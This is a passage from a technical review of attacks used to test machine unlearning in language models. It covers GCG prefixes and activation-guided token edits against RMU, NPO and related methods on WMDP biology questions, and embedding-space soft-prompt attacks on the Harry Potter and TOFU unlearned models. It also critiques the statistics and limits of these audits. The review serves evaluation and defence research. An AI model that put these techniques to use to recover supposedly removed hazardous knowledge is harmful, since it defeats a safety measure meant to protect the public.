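Łucki and colleagues also tried altering the questions themselves instead of adding a prefix, hypothesizing that whether RMU is triggered depends on how the tokenizer splits certain words. Inserting stray characters at regular intervals made no significant difference, but choosing where to insert them did. Their algorithm read the activations after layer 7, found the first token whose activation aligned with the direction of RMU's noise beyond a threshold, broke up or padded that token, and repeated this until no token exceeded the threshold.

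With the best reported threshold, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model on the same edited questions. The edits reduced the RMU model's perplexity on the original model's answers from about 1,600 times the original model's own perplexity to about 16 times. They also helped an RMU version of Mixtral, a larger model.

This method uses no gradients. It needs access to activations and a separate set of edits for each question, so it differs from an attack that uses one universal prefix. But it shows that inputs made of ordinary tokens can recover nearly everything the RMU model had appeared to lose on this test. The search that produced the 53.9% result therefore missed better inputs.

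### The attack on five methods

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027) ran enhanced GCG on a wider set of models. Its benchmark, WMDP++, extends WMDP with attacks and with safe questions close to the hazardous ones. The paper tested the unlearning methods RMU, NPO, SimNPO, ELM and OrthoGrad on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. OrthoGrad removes the part of each forgetting update that would interfere with the retain set.

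The table shows their biology results in per cent. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge, and the MMLU scores are for the unlearned models without an attack.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: attack | Llama-3-8B: MMLU | Zephyr-7B: attack | Zephyr-7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.1 (no attack) | 60.1 | 65.9 (no attack) | 58.7 |
| RMU | 25.0 → 28.1 | 40.2 | 31.7 → 36.4 | 57.6 |
| ELM | 33.2 → 49.1 | 53.9 | 26.6 → 49.3 | 52.8 |
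| NPO | 29.5 → 54.2 | 49.0 | 25.3 → 51.7 | 42.3 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 → 60.1 | 37.1 | 45.6 → 41.4 | 47.4 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 → 62.5 | 53.8 | 30.7 → 47.4 | 52.7 |

On Llama-3-8B, four methods score similarly without an attack but differ by more than 30 points under attack. The prefix closes 84% of the gap for OrthoGrad and 7% for RMU. These results are a good reason to attack unlearned models before ranking them.

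WMDP++ reverses the earlier ranking, with far more recovered from NPO than from RMU on both base models. Łucki and colleagues had recovered more from RMU, and wrote that NPO "shows signs of deep unlearning". Part of the explanation is that the two papers tested different NPO models. Łucki and colleagues trained theirs on multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 had written from the WMDP documents, with a retain loss, and it still scored 52.1% on MMLU. For Zephyr, Diamant and colleagues used another group's public NPO model, which scores 42.3%.

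RMU appeared to resist the attack on Llama-3-8B, but it also damaged the model's general abilities. The model lost a third of its MMLU score, and its accuracy on the 100 safe but specialized biology questions in WMDP++ fell from 100% to 26%, about chance level. The cybersecurity version scored 23.0% on MMLU, slightly below chance. The attack barely changed its WMDP score, from 26.6% to 26.5%, but little can be concluded from that resistance when the model also does no better than guessing on general questions.

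The training settings may be the cause. Diamant and colleagues report an α of 5 for both RMU models on Llama-3-8B. If this is the α in RMU's loss, the weight on preserving the model's behavior on harmless text was far smaller than the 1,200 used in other work.

But general damage does not fully explain why the attack failed. The SimNPO version of Llama-3-8B lost more of its MMLU score than the RMU version, and the prefix still brought its biology score to 60.1%. The RMU version of Zephyr kept nearly all of its MMLU score, yet the attack raised its biology score by less than five points.

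Two other results suggest that the searches in WMDP++ often stopped short of the best available prefix. For SimNPO on Zephyr, the optimized prefix lowered the score from 45.6% to 41.4%, so an empty prefix would have done better. For ELM on Zephyr, the optimized prefix reached 49.3%, but Diamant and colleagues reached 55.8% by putting ordinary high-school and college biology questions, with their answers, before the test question. Crescendo, a scripted conversation that builds up to the question over several turns, reached 54.1%. Neither attack uses the gradient, so their higher scores are one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs.

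### Three scores for RMU on Zephyr

The RMU version of Zephyr in WMDP++ is the same public checkpoint that Łucki and colleagues attacked. They reached 53.9% on it, while Diamant and colleagues reached 36.4% with an attack of the same name and the published code. Since the model is the same, the difference must come from the search or the test format.

The papers contain some clues. Diamant and colleagues list penalties for unnatural and repetitive text among their settings, whereas Łucki and colleagues had removed the fluency term. Such penalties rule out many strings that might have worked. The unattacked checkpoint also scores 31.7% in one paper and 29.9% in the other (without the template), which suggests that they present the questions differently. That could matter a lot because the prefixes are so sensitive to format. The results also depend partly on luck. Łucki and colleagues produced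 at least 24 prefixes of very uneven quality against this model, and Diamant and colleagues ran the search in two stages because its result depends on where it starts.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) report a third score in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, where they used the attack while testing a defence. They trained their own RMU version of Zephyr, and 1,500 steps of enhanced GCG raised its biology score from 28.0% to 30.9%. The paper also reports a lower biology score of 27.4%, for a prefix optimized on cybersecurity data. They describe the search as making a target continuation more likely and do not mention matching activations, so their loss may also have differed.

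| Attack by | RMU checkpoint | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | Public | 29.9 | 53.9 |
| Diamant and colleagues | Public | 31.7 | 36.4 |
| Dang and colleagues | Their own | 28.0 | 30.9 |

The two low scores are false negatives. For the public checkpoint, a prefix that scores 53.9% is known, so a search that ends at 36.4% has missed it or a similar one. For the other checkpoint, Dang and colleagues themselves raised the score to 64.0%, against 64.5% for the original model, by removing the unlearning direction from the activations. Nearly everything the test measures was therefore still in the weights, though the prefix search found almost none of it.

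Their NPO results support the same conclusion with two models from the same laboratory. Dang and colleagues trained two NPO versions of Zephyr with different losses on the retain set. Direction removal restored them to 62.4% and 61.0%, so they had kept about the same amount of knowledge. Enhanced GCG reached 32.2% on the first and 52.9% on the second. This 20-point difference must come mostly from how easy it was to find an effective prefix for each model. From the GCG scores alone, the first model would seem to have forgotten much more.

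Dang and colleagues also tested a method related to RMU that adds a random vector to the original activations. Enhanced GCG raised the unlearned model's biology score from 27.8% to 37.0%, while direction removal raised it to 61.9%.

All this weakens Diamant and colleagues' claim that RMU achieved "robust erasure" on Llama-3-8B, which they make because no attack got the model above 28.1%. They may be right about that model, given how much else it lost. But the same search also recovered almost nothing from the Zephyr checkpoint, where the knowledge was demonstrably present. Direction removal or a little fine-tuning on unrelated text would be a better test of the Llama model, and they report neither. Anyone who writes a new implementation of enhanced GCG can also check it against the public Zephyr checkpoint before relying on its failures. If it cannot get well past 36% there, a low score on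 another model is little evidence of what that model has forgotten.

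## Embedding-space attacks on Harry Potter and TOFU unlearning

A token attack can miss knowledge that a model still has, because it is limited to strings from the vocabulary and changes them one swap at a time. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Leo Schwinn and colleagues removed that restriction by optimizing embedding vectors directly. They tested the attack on the Harry Potter model and on TOFU. They never used the answers they were trying to recover, so their results are easier to interpret than those of most optimized attacks.

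### Signed steps on free vectors

The attack appends 1, 5 or 20 soft tokens to the question and leaves the question and the weights unchanged. The soft tokens start as the embeddings of a row of exclamation marks. At each iteration, the attacker computes the loss L on a target text, takes its gradient with respect to all the soft tokens at once, and makes the update

e ← e − α · sign(∇L)

Here e holds every number in the soft prompt, and the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. The step size α is 0.001, so a number moves by 0.001 whether its gradient entry is 0.5 or 0.00002, and a few large entries cannot dominate the step. Schwinn and colleagues also tried ordinary gradient descent, a version that rescales the gradient to a fixed length, and momentum, but found signed steps the most stable.

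The attacks on unlearned models ran for 100 iterations, with no limit on how far the vectors could move, to show the worst case. In an attack on a single question, a run this short can change each number in a soft token by at most 0.1. A soft token in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so it can move a distance of at most 6.4. Soft tokens can move much further in longer runs. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that unrestricted soft tokens grew to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary embeddings, and it adds a version of the attack that repeatedly shrinks them back to normal length.

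An individual attack fits a separate soft prompt to each question. A universal attack fits one soft prompt e to all N questions by minimizing the average loss

(1/N) · Σ L(question i, e; target i)

Both embedding-space attacks take little compute. Against models trained to refuse harmful requests, the embedding-space attack took a little over one second on average, while GCG took more than 20 minutes. However, the attack stopped working when Schwinn and colleagues replaced the optimized vectors with the nearest real tokens.

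### A target without the answer

For each Harry Potter question, GPT-4 wrote an affirmative opening that leads up to the answer without giving it, and Schwinn and colleagues checked these openings by hand. For example, the attacked model's reply to a question about Harry's godfather starts "Yes, Harry's godfather is", and the model has to supply the name. All TOFU questions shared the target opening "Sure, the answer is".

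This choice of target is the best feature of the experiment because the loss does not involve the name Sirius Black, so the optimization does not reward encoding it in the vectors. This matters because even one soft token can encode a name, and *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that an optimized prefix of ordinary tokens may also carry new information into a model. Chen and colleagues optimized soft tokens toward the answer itself, so this reasoning does not apply to their attack.

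Schwinn and colleagues had the model generate 100 tokens after the question, the soft tokens and the target, which was an affirmative opening such as "Yes, Harry's godfather is". That opening might draw out some names even without soft tokens. They do not report that control, so it is unclear how much of the recovery is due to the optimized vectors. Łucki and colleagues found that supplying the start of an answer did not help an RMU model, but the makers of the Harry Potter model used a very different method.

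### Decoding every layer and counting every attempt

Schwinn and colleagues also looked for answers in the model's activations after its earlier layers. A language model normally multiplies the activation after its last layer by a matrix to get a score for each possible next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activations after earlier layers, which roughly shows what the model would predict if it stopped there.

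At every step of the answer, the multi-layer version of the attack records the top-scoring token at each layer but adds only the last layer's token to the text. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so this yields 32 strings per answer, and a user would see only the one from the last layer. If unlearning had changed the output but left a fact in the middle of the network, one of the other strings might contain it.

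Their measure of success is the cumulative success rate. For n questions, it is

(1/n) · Σ δ(i)

where δ(i) is 1 if the correct answer appears in at least one response to question i, and 0 otherwise. The soft prompt changes at every iteration, so a single run of the attack provides many responses. The version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference is inconsistent about how many. Its main text says 20, spaced evenly through the run, while its appendix says that the unlearning experiments scored all 100. With 32 layers, that makes either 640 or 3,200 strings per question.

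Schwinn and colleagues argue that an unlearned model should not reveal sensitive information even when someone asks repeatedly. This standard is sensible for information like a home address, where a single leak is enough to cause harm. However, their scoring relies on already having the correct answer, which a real attacker would have to pick out from all the wrong ones.

### Fifty-five Harry Potter questions

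GPT-4 wrote the test's 55 short-answer questions, and answers were scored by keyword. The original Llama-2 answered 34.5% correctly (19 questions), and the unlearned model 3.6% (2 questions). The table gives the cumulative success rates under attack reported in the preprint of *Soft Prompt Threats*, with the number of questions each percentage implies.

| Attack and layers decoded | 1 soft token | 5 soft tokens | 20 soft tokens |
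|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, last layer | 20.0% (11) | 16.4% (9) | 14.5% (8) |
| Individual, all layers | 25.5% (14) | 21.8% (12) | 20.0% (11) |
| Universal, last layer | 25.5% (14) | 25.5% (14) | 16.4% (9) |
| Universal, all layers | 30.9% (17) | 30.9% (17) | 25.5% (14) |

The NeurIPS version has the same numbers but includes only the rows for all layers. It adds results for two earlier attacks that also take candidate answers from intermediate layers but do not optimize the input. They scored 7.2% and 9.0%, or about four and five questions.

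Decoding all layers cannot lower the score, because the last layer is one of them. It raised the score by three to five questions in each setting. The first 16 layers contributed nothing, and the last layer gave the most correct answers, so most of what the attack recovered appeared in the model's ordinary output.

The published replies are more persuasive than the percentages. When asked for the name of Hagrid's giant spider, the unlearned model answered "Sprinkles". Under attack, it produced some rambling text and then "Aragog". It also gave Hogsmeade as the village near Hogwarts and, after several emojis and some confused text about which book was meant, Fluffy as the name of the three-headed dog. The attack targets did not contain these names, and a model never trained on text about the books would have almost no chance of producing "Aragog" or "Hogsmeade", even in thousands of attempts.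 At least some of the knowledge was therefore still in the weights.

A universal soft prompt also worked on some questions outside its training set. Schwinn and colleagues optimized one on about a quarter of the questions and tested it on the rest. The best setting, with one soft token and all layers, recovered 12 of 42 answers (28.6%). With only the last layer, the same soft prompt recovered 10, and a soft prompt of 20 tokens recovered 3. When they trained on about half of the questions, the best result fell to 5 of 28. The 28.6% is the best of several settings on a small test set, so it probably overstates how well a new soft prompt would transfer.

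### Why larger soft prompts recovered less

Attacks with twenty soft tokens recovered fewer answers than attacks with one in every row of the table, even though twenty tokens give the optimizer much more freedom. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The loss measures only how probable the opening is, and a soft prompt that makes the opening very probable may leave the model unable to continue sensibly.

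The attack runs long enough to overfit. Against models that refuse harmful requests, individual attacks produced the affirmative opening after nine iterations on average. If unlearned models behave similarly, most of the 100 iterations only make an already likely opening more likely. A soft prompt of 20 tokens also has 81,920 adjustable numbers, so there are many more ways to force the opening with vectors unlike any the model was trained on. A universal soft prompt is less able to overfit because it has to work on all the questions, which would explain why universal attacks did better.

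Schwinn and colleagues support this with a plot of perturbation size, in which larger perturbations went with higher perplexity and fewer correct answers. That fits their explanation, but perturbations also tend to grow over the iterations of a run, so the plot cannot separate the effect of size from that of more iterations. Testing a cap on size would have helped to separate the two, but they did not do this.

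The differences are also small. With 20 soft tokens instead of 1, individual attacks succeeded on three fewer questions and universal attacks on three to five fewer. On TOFU, the same change raised scores by 0.01 or 0.02 on the questions used to optimize the attack but lowered them by 0.01 to 0.03 on held-out questions. Overfitting plausibly explains the Harry Potter results, but there is too little data to treat it as a general rule about soft prompts.

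### Many attempts against one

Schwinn and colleagues describe the best attack's 30.9% as close to the original model's 34.5%. They also combined the attack with random sampling, which raised the score to 38.2% (21 questions), above the original. This doesn't show that the attack recovered everything, because the original model had one attempt at each question and the attacked model had many. Nobody reports how the original would have scored with the same number of attempts, or under the same attack.

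It would probably have scored much higher. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured the effect of repeated attempts on TOFU, where a retrained model is available. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the task of forgetting 10% of the authors. For each question they drew 200 random responses, and a separate language model judged whether each response implied the correct answer. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the best of k responses. When each response is simply right or wrong, this is the cumulative success rate for k random attempts. If c of the n responses to a question are correct, they estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts as

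1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose that 2 of the 200 responses to a question are correct. A single attempt then succeeds 1% of the time, but 100 attempts have a 75% chance of including a correct answer.

The table gives some of their results. GradDiff (gradient difference) combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. BLUR-NPO is a later variant of NPO.

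| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all authors | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |

The model that knew the authors answered 29% of the questions correctly on its first attempt and 89% within 128 attempts, so comparing its first attempt with another model's best of 128 would be meaningless. The retrained model had never seen the forgotten authors, but by the judge's standard it still answered 62% of the questions correctly within 128 attempts. Many TOFU questions ask for things like a genre or a parent's profession, which a model can guess. In another example, about a Polish bus route whose number was changing from 666, a model retrained without the article produced the right new number,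 669, within 64 attempts.

Much of the rise in these scores comes from guessing, although Reisizadeh and colleagues treat it as leakage from the unlearned models. Between 1 and 128 attempts, the NPO model gained 0.54 and the retrained model gained 0.45. The gap between the two, which grew from 0.04 to 0.12, is the better estimate of what NPO left behind. BLUR-NPO scored below the retrained model throughout, so this measure shows no sign that it retained anything about the authors.

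Guessing is less of a problem for the Harry Potter questions, since many of the answers are invented names. But some answers may be easier to guess, and keyword scoring accepts a correct word anywhere in a long reply. Running the same attack on a model with no knowledge of the books would show how many of the 17 questions can be answered by luck. Schwinn and colleagues report no such control, and no suitable Llama-2 model exists.

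With only 55 questions, the 95% confidence interval for 17 successes runs from about 20% to 44%. The rise from 2 successes to 17 is too large to be noise, but the test cannot reliably rank attacks that differ by three or four questions.

### Sampling without an attack

Schwinn and colleagues also asked the unlearned model each question 100 times with no soft tokens. They sampled each next token from the model's ten most likely, using a temperature setting to control how often they drew less likely ones. The preprint gives the cumulative success rate at five temperatures.

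| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative success rate | 7.3% | 12.7% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 9.1% |

The 27.8% figure for plain sampling is probably a misprint, though it appears in both versions of the paper. No whole number of questions out of 55 gives that percentage, and 15 would give 27.3%. Either way, plain sampling did at least as well as the best embedding-space attack on the last layer alone, which succeeded on 14 questions. The embedding-space attack did better than plain sampling only when it also used the other layers.

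This comparison slightly favours sampling because Schwinn and colleagues chose the temperature on the test questions, and favours it more if they scored only 20 attempts per question for the embedding-space attack. Still, it suggests that most of this knowledge could be extracted without the optimized vectors. The unlearned model already gave the correct names a small probability, and repeated sampling was enough to find them.

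The soft tokens did make correct answers more frequent. Among embedding-space attempts that produced the affirmative opening, 9.7% were correct, compared with an average of 3.6% of sampled responses, which is the same as the unlearned model's score with a single attempt. Someone who has to read every response would prefer the embedding-space attack, but for an auditor who only wants to know whether a name is still in the model, sampling is simpler and needs no gradient access.

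### What ROUGE measures on TOFU

For TOFU, Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on all 200 fictional authors and then unlearned two of them. The dataset has 40 questions about these two. They made one unlearned model with gradient ascent and one with gradient difference. The models scored 0.28 and 0.26 without an attack, and between 0.49 and 0.54 under attack, regardless of the number of soft tokens or whether the attack was individual or universal. A universal soft prompt trained on a quarter of the questions scored up to 0.52 on the others according to the appendix's table, or 0.41 according to the text beside it.

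These are ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many individual words a response shares with the reference answer, not the share of questions answered correctly. Schwinn and colleagues used a cumulative form that takes one score from a set of responses to each question. They write in both versions of the paper that they took the minimum, but presumably meant the maximum, since they wanted to measure the worst leak.

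ROUGE is a poor measure of leaked facts on this dataset because TOFU's reference answers are full sentences that repeat much of the question. One reference answer in the dataset paper by Maini and colleagues is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". The same sentence ending in "Romance" would match eight of the ten reference words, for a recall of 0.8, without revealing her genre, while the answer "Historical Fiction" would reveal it and score only 0.2. Reisizadeh and colleagues avoided ROUGE on TOFU because they found that it gave high scores to answers with the wrong facts.

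Scores from models that never learned the facts make the problem worse. Maini and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B's ROUGE-L recall on samples from the dataset, which was 0.364 before fine-tuning and 0.985 after. The same responses would score at least as high on ROUGE-1 recall, which ignores word order. The comparison is rough because the model and the questions are not exactly the same as in the attack, but it suggests that the unlearned models, at 0.28 and 0.26, did worse than a model with no knowledge of the authors in the dataset.

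Part of the rise to about 0.5 may therefore come from the model writing normal sentences again. Gradient ascent can damage a model's ability to write, and a soft prompt that gets it to answer in TOFU's usual style would raise the overlap without recovering any facts. Taking the best of many responses would raise it further. The scores are also well below the 0.985 that a model gets when it knows the answers. The attack may have recovered some biographical facts, but the ROUGE scores cannot show that it did.

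Schwinn and colleagues could easily have found out by running the same attack, with the same number of attempts, on a model fine-tuned only on TOFU's other 198 authors. They could also have checked the responses for names, dates and book titles, as they did for Harry Potter.

The NeurIPS version adds another experiment with the same difficulty. The experiment optimized a universal soft prompt on 527 pairs of sentences from the first Harry Potter book, using the second sentence of each pair as the target, and tested it on 100 other pairs. The ROUGE-1 score of Llama-3-8B, which had not undergone unlearning, rose from 0.11 to 0.22. Because the targets were real text from the book, the soft prompt could have learned the characters' names and the book's style from them.

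### Later methods

Later evaluations of unlearning have tended to use other attacks. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested NPO, SimNPO, RMU and several newer methods, but only with random sampling. They also proposed their own method, RULE, which repeatedly samples from the model during unlearning and adds any leaked answers to the forget set. On TOFU, it kept the score at 0.041 after 128 attempts. The retrained model scored 0.622, so the two would be easy to tell apart, and RULE misses the retraining standard by scoring too low rather than too high. It is not known whether soft tokens could recover the answers. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) used four attacks, including activation steering and GCG, but none optimized embeddings.

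*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) tested soft prompts on unlearned models, some of which had been edited only at selected components. It optimized the prompts to produce the correct answers on half of the forget set and measured accuracy on the other half. In most tasks and models, the prompts recovered little. Where they worked better, accuracy on the held-out half passed 60% for models whose edited components were chosen by tracing their effect on the output, but stayed below 40% for models edited at the components that look up facts and for models edited without selecting components.

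## Soft prompts that produce text the model never learned

An embedding-space attack that targets the correct answer can succeed on a model that has never seen that answer. Chen and colleagues showed this by attacking models that never saw the forget set, and then by using strings of random characters as targets.

### Counting soft tokens

Chen and colleagues asked whether soft prompts could be used to audit unlearning. Their auditor has a model that learned the forget set and a copy that a developer has edited to forget it, and counts the soft tokens an attack needs to make each one produce the correct answers. If the unlearning worked, the edited copy should be harder to attack and so require more tokens.

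The attack appends one soft token to the question, initialized with the embedding of a random real token. It then optimizes the soft token to make the model produce the complete answer, using AdamW, a standard training algorithm, for up to 3,000 iterations. If this fails, the attack doubles the number of soft tokens and tries again, to a limit of 16 tokens. Chen and colleagues ran the attack five times per question and averaged the soft-token counts.

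On TOFU, they tested seven unlearning methods on the task of forgetting 10% of the authors. Three use gradient ascent, either alone, with the retain loss from gradient difference, or with a KL loss that, as Ren and colleagues describe, penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities on the retain set. Another three do the same with NPO. The seventh trains the model to answer "I don't know". The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the number of soft tokens.

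| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 ± 3.25 | 3.11 ± 3.15 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 ± 3.35 | 3.21 ± 3.19 |
| "I don't know" | 3.40 ± 3.20 | 3.33 ± 3.09 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.34 ± 3.97 | 3.21 ± 3.87 |
| Gradient difference | 3.06 ± 3.34 | 3.11 ± 3.40 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 3.08 ± 3.31 | 3.12 ± 3.17 |
| NPO | 3.11 ± 3.27 | 3.12 ± 3.27 |
| NPO with gradient difference | 3.15 ± 3.24 | 3.16 ± 3.16 |
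| NPO with KL | 3.23 ± 3.62 | 3.24 ± 3.57 |

All the models needed about three soft tokens. When Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 iterations, one or two were enough for every answer.

The plain Llama models in the first row had never read about these invented authors, yet the attack made them recite the biographies with about the same number of soft tokens as in the other rows. The facts must therefore have come from the attack. Without the first row, similar counts before and after unlearning could mean that the unlearning had removed nothing.

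The count in the second row is surprisingly high. After fine-tuning on TOFU, the Llama-2-7B that Maini and colleagues tested reproduced the answers almost word for word without soft tokens. A model like that should need very few, yet the trained model here needed about as many as the one that had not learned the answers. The count seems to depend mostly on how well the optimization goes from its random start, which would also explain why a longer search reduced it to one or two.

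The Harry Potter results are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues left out the original Llama-2 because they had used it to write the questions and answers, so the unlearned model can't be compared with its original version. The unlearned model needed an average of 4.63 soft tokens with the prompt format from its download page, 6.50 with two line breaks added, and 4.12 with a chat template. Llama-3, which had not undergone unlearning, needed 5.61. Without three difficult prompts, the unlearned model's averages fall to 4.05, 4.60 and 1.61.

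In early experiments with the chat template, Chen and colleagues also found that the unlearned model revealed all the supposedly forgotten information when they paraphrased the questions by hand. This is better evidence of what the weights retain than the soft-token counts, provided that the paraphrases did not contain the answers.

### What the t-tests leave open

Chen and colleagues compared the models in pairs with Welch's t-test, whose p-value estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. No p-value was below the usual threshold of 0.05. The lowest on TOFU was 0.509, for the trained Llama-2 against the version trained to answer "I don't know". They correctly concluded that there was not enough evidence to call any model harder to attack. The results don't prove that the models are equally hard to attack, because the standard deviations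 are as large as the averages and a test on such noisy data can easily miss a real difference.

How easily depends on the number of measurements. If each average comes from n measurements with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference is

√((s₁² + s₂²) / n)

The lowest p-value, 0.509, comes from two averages that differ by 0.45 soft tokens. Given the reported standard deviations, this implies about 47 measurements per model. At that sample size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the never-trained and trained Llama-2 runs from about −1.2 to 1.5 soft tokens. The never-trained model could therefore need 50% more soft tokens than the trained one, and this test would probably not detect the difference.

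The source of the number 47 is unclear, since the forget set has 400 questions and each had five runs. With one measurement per question, the same difference of 0.45 would give a p-value of about 0.05. That would still be weak evidence, because nine models make 36 pairs, so a few low p-values are likely by chance.

A better test would compare the models question by question, since they all face the same questions and much of the spread may come from some answers being harder to produce than others. To show that two models are equally hard to attack, the researchers would also have to decide in advance how large a difference matters and show that the confidence interval excludes it. A finer measure would also help, because the attack doubles the number of soft tokens after each failure, so an answer that needs five counts as eight.

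The audit is still unreliable. A difference of 0.12 soft tokens between a model that has learned the answers and one that hasn't is useless in practice, even if a larger experiment showed it to be real. The attack also succeeded on models that had never been trained on the facts, which is clear without a significance test.

Chen and colleagues also looked for a difference in the optimized vectors themselves. They trained a classifier to distinguish soft tokens fitted to the never-trained model from those fitted to the trained one. The classifier separated its training examples, but its results on soft tokens from the unlearned models were inconclusive.

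### Random characters

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues used random strings, which a language model couldn't guess the way it might guess parts of an invented biography. They drew each character at random from the 94 visible characters on a standard keyboard, then optimized a soft prompt to make the model output the string. The soft prompt was the whole input, with no question.

Chen and colleagues needed only one soft token to produce strings of 150 characters, and with ten they produced strings of more than 400. They tested five strings of each length and found a working soft prompt for all of them. Some runs failed and they had to restart from a different random seed, but no string needed more than ten restarts. The paper sometimes describes the strings as 150 and 400 random tokens, but the experiment used characters. These lengths are not upper limits, because they stopped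 there for lack of computing power.

A random string of 150 characters is almost certainly not in any model's training data, and the chance of producing it by luck is about one in 10²⁹⁶. When a soft token makes a model output such a string, everything specific to the string must be in the soft token, and the model contributes only a general ability to turn vectors into text.

In their preprint, Chen and colleagues call soft token attacks "overly powerful" and inappropriate for checking unlearning. In the published abstract, they write more carefully that such attacks "can be an inadequate tool" and can elicit any information "in a strong auditor setting". The change matters because their auditor already has the full answer.

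### Training a vector instead of the weights

Chen and colleagues explain the result by comparing the attack with prompt tuning, an alternative to fine-tuning that takes less compute. In prompt tuning, a developer adapts a model to a task by freezing its weights and training only a soft prompt on many examples of the task. The attack does the same with a single example. If a model repeats a sentence after being fine-tuned on it, that isn't evidence that the model already knew the sentence, and the same is true if the model repeats it after a soft prompt was trained on it.

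Researchers who study what language models represent encountered this problem before unlearning became popular. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained prefixes to extract linguistic information from GPT-2, and warned that a prefix might learn the task on its own. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the method did much better than chance but barely better than always giving the most common label. The prefix had apparently learned which label was most common, a small amount of information, but one that did not come from the model.

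Kuratov and colleagues measured how much text a soft prompt can hold. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), they used a range of frozen language models. For each text, they trained one vector, placed before the text, to make the model reproduce it. They counted a text as stored if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly when given the correct text before each one.

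The experiments used three kinds of text: old books from Project Gutenberg, which the models had probably seen in training; fan fiction published after October 2024, which they had not seen; and a list of random words. The table shows the results for one vector in Llama-3.1-8B. Tokens gained are those that the model predicts correctly only with the vector, and the last column is the reduction in the model's total uncertainty about the text.

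| Text | Longest text stored (tokens) | Tokens gained | Uncertainty removed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old books | 1,568 | 1,094 | 4,866 |
| New fan fiction | 1,568 | 1,072 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 623 | 4,541 |

The model could store twice as much ordinary prose as random words because it can predict much of the prose without the vector. The vector supplies only the rest, an amount that was similar for all three kinds of text. Smaller models stored less. Pythia-160M, an older model about one-fiftieth the size, stored 80 tokens of prose and 65 of random words.

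Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16. Kuratov and colleagues extrapolate that 128 vectors would be enough for Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce *The Hobbit*.

Their results suggest why counting soft tokens failed as an audit. Let H be the model's uncertainty about a text before the vector is added, and C the most that one vector can remove. The uncertainty that remains is roughly

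max(0, H − C)

For Llama-3.1-8B, the capacity C of one soft token is about 4,800 bits. A text with an H of 3,000 bits fits in one soft token, while a text with an H of 6,000 bits exceeds its capacity by 1,200. H is lower for a text the model has already learned, so in principle the soft prompt has to supply less information. But this changes the number of soft tokens needed only if the text is long enough to fill at least one. The answer to a TOFU question is far too short for that, so one soft token can hold it whether or not the model was trained on it.

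Longer passages might work better, though the table gives some reason to doubt it. Llama-3.1-8B stored no more text from the old books than from the new fan fiction, so having probably seen the books in training gave it no visible advantage. Text that a model had memorized word for word should have a much lower H, but Kuratov and colleagues did not test such text separately.

### What prompt tuning can and cannot teach

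Theoretical work on soft prompts seems at first to contradict the claim that they can produce text a model never learned. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) argue that prompts can draw out skills a model already has but may not be able to teach it new ones. If that were also true of facts, a successful soft prompt would be good evidence that the model knew the answer.

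The same paper contains a proof that it isn't true in general. With a vocabulary of V tokens, changing one ordinary input token can produce at most V different outputs, because everything after it is determined. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer (the type of network behind these language models) in which changing one soft token can produce every possible sequence of N tokens, of which there are Vᴺ. The construction is very simple. The soft token has N numbers, and each number stores one token of the output:

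s = ((y₁ − 1)/V, …, (yₙ − 1)/V)

Here y₁ is the vocabulary position of the first output token, and yₙ is that of the last. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, the output 4, 9, 2 becomes the soft token (0.3, 0.8, 0.1). The network decodes these numbers in order. It can produce the answer without having learned it, because the soft token is a lookup table that contains the answer.

This network is hand-built, and ordinary language models don't work this way. But in a real model, LLaMA-7B, the 32,000 vocabulary tokens led to 24,426 different continuations, while an incomplete search over a single soft token found 46,812 different sequences of ten tokens.

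The limits they prove concern attention, the operation in which each position in the text takes a weighted average of information from other positions. They studied prefix-tuning, which inserts trained vectors at every layer and is therefore more powerful than a soft prompt. With a prefix of one vector, the output of an attention head (one of several such operations that run in parallel in a layer) at some position becomes

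a · v + (1 − a) · t

where t is the output without the prefix, v is a fixed vector that depends only on the prefix, and a is the share of attention that the prefix takes. The prefix takes some attention from every other position in the same proportion. If a position drew twice as much from one word as from another before, it still does, so the prefix can only push the output in a fixed direction. In later layers it can also change the relative attention, though still less freely than fine-tuning can.

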